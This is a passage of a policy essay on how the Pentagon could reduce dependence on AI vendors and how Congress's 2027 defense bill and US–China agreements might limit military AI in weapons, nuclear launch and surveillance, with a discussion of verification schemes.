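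The Pentagon needs the same authority to exclude Chinese suppliers that might be spying. If it uses the power carelessly against an American company, judges may examine the next designation more skeptically, even if it is justified. This may be the better argument about China, though FAI doesn't present it as one.

### Ways to depend less on any vendor

The Pentagon has chosen to buy from several vendors, and adding a new one takes much longer than updating a model from an established one. The Pentagon spent 18 months vetting Anthropic before granting its top secret clearance, and Grok reached GenAI.mil more than seven months after Hegseth announced in January that the military would use it. By contrast, one new version of Gemini took four days, well within Hegseth's 30-day target. Testing the models may cost more than licensing them. A military that uses three models for ten kinds of task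 has 30 combinations to test, and ten more whenever one of the vendors releases a new version.

A buyer can also design its systems so that the model is easy to replace. The software sends each question in a standard format that any approved model can answer. Maven seems to work somewhat like this, which would explain why it stopped using Claude months before the last of the other classified systems did. The buyer must also keep its own copies of the data, instructions and test questions, because it can't easily leave a vendor that holds them.

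Maven also shows the limits of this approach, because Palantir owns the software around the model. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems. The military can now change the model inside Maven within months, but it depends more than ever on Palantir. If Palantir refused a use or doubled its price, the Pentagon would have no obvious second supplier. Toh and Mullins cite a similar problem in the Navy, which couldn't move its custom cloud off Microsoft's Azure without rebuilding it. Michael has warned about relying on one model, and relying on one platform should worry him at least as much.

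Open-weight models would protect the Pentagon from a vendor that changes its mind. Once the military has downloaded a model, nobody can withdraw it, and military engineers can retrain it if it refuses too much. The PLA's orders suggest that running such a model takes few chips. But many of the strong open models come from China, and a Chinese model inside an American targeting system is close to what Congress wrote the supply-chain laws to prevent. American open models such as Meta's Llama avoid that problem. However, the PLA can download the same file on the same day, so an open model by itself gives the United States no lead over China. Any advantage would have to come from the military's own data and how well its people use the model.

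The government could also build its own model. Training one that competes with Anthropic's or Google's would be extremely expensive. The largest AI data center has the computing capacity of roughly 1.1 million H100s, and at about $25,000 per chip, that many would cost nearly $30 billion, not counting buildings or electricity. Far less computing capacity could be enough for a government model, but building it would probably take years, and the Pentagon would have to hire researchers away from companies that pay much more.

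Toh and Mullins make the more modest recommendation that the government rebuild its ability to develop, maintain and oversee the most important parts of its AI infrastructure, especially the data that models learn from, while continuing to buy commercial products. They trace the military's dependence to decisions since the late 1970s to outsource technology, which they say failed to bring the lower costs that officials expected. They accept that rebuilding would be inefficient at first and don't estimate the cost. It wouldn't produce a government version of Claude, but the Pentagon would own the data and employ people who understood it, and would keep both when it next changed vendors.

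## Limits set by Congress or by agreement with China

Congress could decide which military uses of AI should be off limits for every vendor, and the United States and China could agree on limits for both militaries. Either would take the decision away from Amodei and Hegseth, whereas a change of vendor by the Pentagon would leave the question unsettled.

Members of Congress made their main attempt to set limits in 2026 through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the law that sets defense policy and authorizes military spending. Congress passes an NDAA every year, so members attach measures to it that would probably fail on their own.

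### The defense bill for 2027

Each chamber's armed services committee wrote its own version. The House passed its bill on July 22. The Senate committee approved its version in June by 18 votes to 9, but the full Senate never took it up. A motion to begin debate on July 14 got 50 of the 60 votes it needed, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). Negotiators therefore worked from the House's bill and the Senate committee's. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the agreed text on December 8. Both chambers still have to pass it, and Trump has to sign it.

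Negotiators can rewrite or drop anything in either version, so what each committee wanted in the earlier drafts may not become law. In July, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) warned in *The NDAA* that the final rules on autonomous weapons could differ substantially from both drafts.

Most of the ideas came from Democratic senators, who introduced several bills in early June. Mark Kelly proposed the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, and Adam Schiff proposed the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, or HALO Act. Kirsten Gillibrand's bill included a ban on using AI to target nuclear weapons. The Senate committee mostly followed a fourth bill, by Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and added large parts of Kelly's. The Republican majority accepted this language into the base text, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI,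 Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

| Proposal | Sponsors | Substance | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate committee's NDAA | Coons and Reed wrote the bill behind its main AI provisions | Human judgement over force; no nuclear launch decisions by AI; limits on surveillance in the US | Committee approved it in June; joint text with the House released December 8 |
| House NDAA | Mike Rogers and Adam Smith | The Pentagon must update its policies on autonomous weapons and on AI that influences the use of force | House passed it July 22; joint text released December 8 |
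| Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act | Kelly, with Suhas Subramanyam in the House | Human judgement when autonomous weapons use force | Referred to committee June 4; large parts went into the Senate NDAA |
| HALO Act | Schiff | Design and safety rules for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons | Referred to committee June 8 |
| Gillibrand's bill | Gillibrand | Includes a ban on AI for nuclear targeting | Introduced June 2; the Senate committee left out the targeting ban |

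### Weapons and nuclear launch

The Senate committee started from the Pentagon's standard, the "appropriate levels of human judgment" in Directive 3000.09, and tried to make it more specific. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and shut it down. The weapon would need a fail-safe way to return to manual control and would have to record the data and logic it used to select targets. The Pentagon's testing office would check that the weapon works against an enemy that adapts. The Pentagon would also have to record failures, unintended behavior and near misses in a central repository.

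None of this bans fully autonomous weapons. The committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI, and wanted a new command for robotic systems. Michael's missile shield would probably be legal, since an operator can watch it and switch it off without approving each shot. Drones attacking landing craft in the Taiwan Strait would probably be legal too, as long as they stay connected to an operator.

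If the Chinese navy jams the connection, the operator can no longer supervise the drones or call them back. The designers could program them to fly home when they lose contact, which would satisfy the Senate's rule but give the PLA an easy defense. Or they could let the drones keep hunting for ten minutes and then shut down, and lawyers would have to decide whether a timer counts as a method of termination. This is the clearest case in which the rule might weaken American forces against China, and Congress would do well to address it in the text.

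A statute would also be harder to change than the directive. Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board can waive the directive, and Trump has ordered Hegseth to update it. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) explain in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that Kelly's provision would effectively override Trump's order by keeping humans in the kill chain. But the directive already has a waiver for "urgent military need", and Basumallik and colleagues note that the Senate draft doesn't specify whether this waiver would remain.

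The Senate draft would forbid AI from making any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Members of both parties had sought this ban in 2023. This limit is the easiest to accept, because hardly anyone in Washington wants AI to decide whether to start a nuclear war. Gillibrand's targeting ban would be a bigger loss for the military, because software that tracks mobile missile launchers is useful.

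The House took a looser approach to weapons. Its committee gave the Pentagon a year to update its policy and told it to identify the commanders responsible for authorizing, supervising and ending each use of force. But an House amendment goes beyond the autonomous weapons that are usually debated to cover AI "intended to support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions" about force, including target development, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems*. That description fits Maven Smart System. Because people approved the strike on the school in Minab, a rule for weapons that fire by themselves would not have applied to it, but a policy for software that recommends targets could have. The House left the content of that policy to the Pentagon.

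### Domestic surveillance

The Senate draft would ban the military from using AI to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). Read literally, this is stricter than Anthropic's limit, which covers only bulk surveillance. It would stop a counterintelligence office from using AI to profile the owners of 20 million phones, or to follow one suspected Chinese agent in San Diego. Congress surely doesn't want to prevent the latter, so the protection depends on the exceptions in the final law. The Arms Control Association found the committee's surveillance language less specific than that of the other Democratic proposals.

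A limit on the military would also leave out the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security, and Michael says domestic surveillance is their job. A general law on purchased data would cover more agencies. In April 2024 the House voted 219 to 199 to pass the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have stopped law enforcement and intelligence agencies from buying personal data that they would otherwise need a court order to obtain. The Senate never voted on the bill.

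### What a statute would do to vendors' contracts

No section heading in the Senate committee's bill, *Senate Bill 4784*, mentions usage policies. The bill has sections on competition in AI procurement, adding alternative models to the Pentagon's generative AI platform, and information about supply-chain risk. These might make the Pentagon less dependent on one vendor, but their headings don't suggest that Congress meant to decide whether a vendor may set terms stricter than the law.

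Even so, a statute would change what vendors' existing contracts permit. Google's and xAI's agreements allow "any lawful use," so if Congress banned a use, they would stop permitting it the same day. No company would have to renegotiate and risk the treatment Anthropic received. A vendor that wanted stricter limits than the statute required would still have to ask for them, as Anthropic did in February, and take the same risk. Anthropic would still disagree with the Pentagon about fully autonomous weapons, because the Senate draft allows them.

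### The case for legislation and the objections to it

Both sides of the Anthropic dispute have said things that favor a statute. Michael objected to a company adding rules "above and beyond what Congress has passed", an objection that would not apply to a statute. Amodei wanted Congress to set the guardrails. A law would apply equally to OpenAI and to new or little-known companies, and it would still apply if the Pentagon built its own model.

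Outside groups have made the same request. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* called in October for "robust guardrails" in the 2027 bill. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, praised the Senate draft and criticized the House draft for not strengthening human control of weapons. Rocco's *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons* reports that the group's poll found 75 percent of Americans want meaningful human judgement in decisions about lethal force, "rather than being left entirely to AI systems". That wording makes it easy to agree, and the result doesn't show what people think of a drone that chooses its own targets inside an area a commander picked. The group's president is Brad Carson, the former Army lawyer whose political group receives money from Anthropic.

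Legislation is slow, as the previous year's defense act shows. It told the Pentagon to develop a standard way of assessing its AI models by June 2027 and to finish assessing its major systems by January 2028, two years after the law passed. Vendors will have replaced those models several times by then. The act also gave the Pentagon until April 1, 2026, to set up a committee of senior officials to prepare for much more advanced AI, including that of American adversaries. Three months after that deadline, Basumallik and colleagues found no public sign that the committee existed.

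Slow lawmaking is less of a problem for rules that stay relevant for longer. A law requiring a person to be answerable for each attack could last decades, while a ban on using a particular model for targeting would be out of date within months. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that the more technical requirements expire after one or two years, so that Congress has to review them. This fits the NDAA well, since Congress writes a new one every year, but a protection could lapse in a year when Congress is busy with something else.

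The objection about flexibility is stronger. Nobody in Congress can foresee how a war with China would go, and a commander losing ships can't wait for Congress to amend the law. The usual remedy is a waiver that officials must report. Under the previous year's act, the Pentagon must tell Congress within 30 days of waiving Directive 3000.09, explaining why and how long the waiver should last. Congress could attach the same condition to the new rules. Officials could then act at once in an emergency, but in a short war Congress might learn of the waiver only after the fighting had ended. A ban on domestic surveillance needs no waiver, because such surveillance would rarely decide a battle.

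Enforcement is also a problem, because the Senate draft relies on the Pentagon's testing office, and the Pentagon has asked to cut that office's budget by two thirds. The rules would have little effect if the office had no staff to apply them.

The democratic argument for a statute is a little weaker in practice than in theory. Few members will vote on the AI rules separately, because the rules are a few sections of a bill that authorizes more than a trillion dollars. Kelly voted against the Senate committee's bill even though it contained his own provision, saying of the administration, "We cannot write them another blank check." Still, his vote is public, and Arizonans can vote him out of office for it.

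### The statements in Lima and Shenzhen

A law passed by Congress doesn't bind China's military, so officials can always object that it restrains only one side. An agreement between the two governments would answer that objection.

The first step came on November 16, 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima. They affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", and both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting. The statement had no definitions, inspections or penalties. It also required little change from either side. The United States had announced a similar policy in its 2022 nuclear review, and the Chinese Communist Party distrusts its own generals, so it is unlikely to give a computer program control of its missiles.

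The Lima statement covers the decision to launch, but not the information behind it. If software wrongly reported 40 incoming missiles, a president with ten minutes to decide could believe the report and order a nuclear strike, and the decision would still be under full human control. An agreement to reduce this danger would have to cover early warning, which both countries keep secret.

In November 2026 Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans must be involved in military decisions made with AI. That would go far beyond the Lima agreement on nuclear weapons, since it would also cover conventional weapons and perhaps target lists. But Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks contained such an agreement. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front*, the Chinese account said that the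 two countries should keep AI "always under human control", which could refer to civilian AI as well as weapons.

Without a text, it is unclear what "involved" means. A commander who chooses where to send a swarm is involved in what it does there, and so is an officer who approves 50 targets after a glance. Both militaries could therefore comply with Bessent's version without changing any of their weapons.

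### How inspection changes the race argument

In the earlier example of a weapon that works, each country gets 3 points if both hold back, 2 if both deploy it, and 4 if it alone deploys it. An agreement to hold back would move both from 2 points to 3. But each country would still have an incentive to break the agreement, because even if it were certain its rival would comply, it could gain a point by deploying the weapon.

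Inspection changes this. Suppose countries get these points every year and the agreement is meant to last eleven years. A country that complies throughout gets 33 points. One that cheats gets 4 in the first year. Inspectors then have one chance to catch it, and they succeed with probability *d*. If they do, the rival deploys the weapon too and the cheat gets 2 points in each of the ten remaining years. Otherwise it keeps getting 4. The cheat can expect 4 + 10(4 − 2*d*) points, or 44 − 20*d*, which is less than 33 only when *d* is more than 0.55. The numbers are made up, but they show that imperfect inspection can be enough to deter cheating, provided the rival can catch up before the cheat's head start wins a war.

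For military AI, even a 55 percent chance of detection would be hard to achieve. Nuclear inspectors had large objects to count. Under the New START treaty, the United States and Russia could each make up to 18 inspection visits a year to the other's missile, submarine and bomber bases. But a drone that needs permission to fire looks exactly like one that doesn't. The difference may be one software setting, which a crew could change on the way to battle, months after an inspector approved the drone.

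Reading the software would not help much either. The inspectors would need to know that the program they read is the one that will run in a war, and while reading it they could learn how to fool it, so neither military would let them read it. Anthropic, an American company with a security clearance, could not see how its own government used Claude, and a Chinese inspector would see less.

Inspectors could find data centers more easily because they are large and use a lot of electricity. Limits on computing power might therefore work for training frontier models. But they would do little to stop anyone from running a finished model, which one PLA laboratory planned to do with sixteen chips.

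### Proposals for verification, and the sceptics

One proposal is to check records of attacks instead of weapons. In a 2013 paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann suggested that militaries keep tamper-proof evidence of human control. A simple version would work like this:

1. When an operator approves an attack, the system saves what the operator saw, the order and the time.
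2. A program computes a short code from that file. Changing anything in the file would produce a different code.
3. The military gives the code to an international body and keeps the file secret.
4. If another country later disputes the attack, the military hands over the file, and the body checks that it still matches the code.

A military might conceivably accept the scheme, because it reveals nothing about an attack unless somebody questions that attack. The record-keeping in the Senate's draft would give the United States much of the necessary data. But a matching code proves only that nobody has since altered the file. It can't prove that the operator thought about the target, and a country could leave its illegal attacks out of the system. The scheme also would not have revealed any problem with the approval of the Minab strike.

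Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth of the Center for a New American Security suggested in 2022 that countries restrict the physical characteristics or observable behavior of AI-enabled systems when they can't inspect the software. For example, a treaty might cap the number of armed drones a ship may carry, or require uncrewed ships to stay a minimum distance from the other side's crewed ones. These rules would restrict some harmless equipment and miss some dangerous software, but satellites and sailors could detect violations.

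Scharre and Michael Horowitz had earlier proposed a less ambitious agreement, on how autonomous systems should behave when they meet. They modeled it on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, through which the American and Soviet navies tried to avoid collisions and misunderstandings. Their agreement wouldn't limit anyone's weapons, but it would help if a Chinese drone boat rammed an American one and neither government knew whether somebody had ordered it. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios, so the two governments now have a place to discuss such an agreement.

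Sceptics can point to the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, which had no inspections. The Soviet Union joined it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons program in the world. Sceptics can also cite a 2018 paper for talks at the United Nations, in which China described the weapons of concern as ones that, among other things, nobody can stop once they have started. Almost any weapon with an off switch would fall outside that description, so China could support a ban and still build nearly everything it wants. The same paper might suit the Pentagon, whose directive doesn't prohibit any particular weapon either.

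A sceptic could add that an unverified agreement would restrain the United States more than China, because lawyers, journalists and Congress watch American officers. This is a good reason not to rely on a promise about drone swarms, where a secret advantage could decide a battle, but a much weaker one for nuclear launch, where a country gains little by secretly letting a program decide and could be destroyed if the program is wrong.
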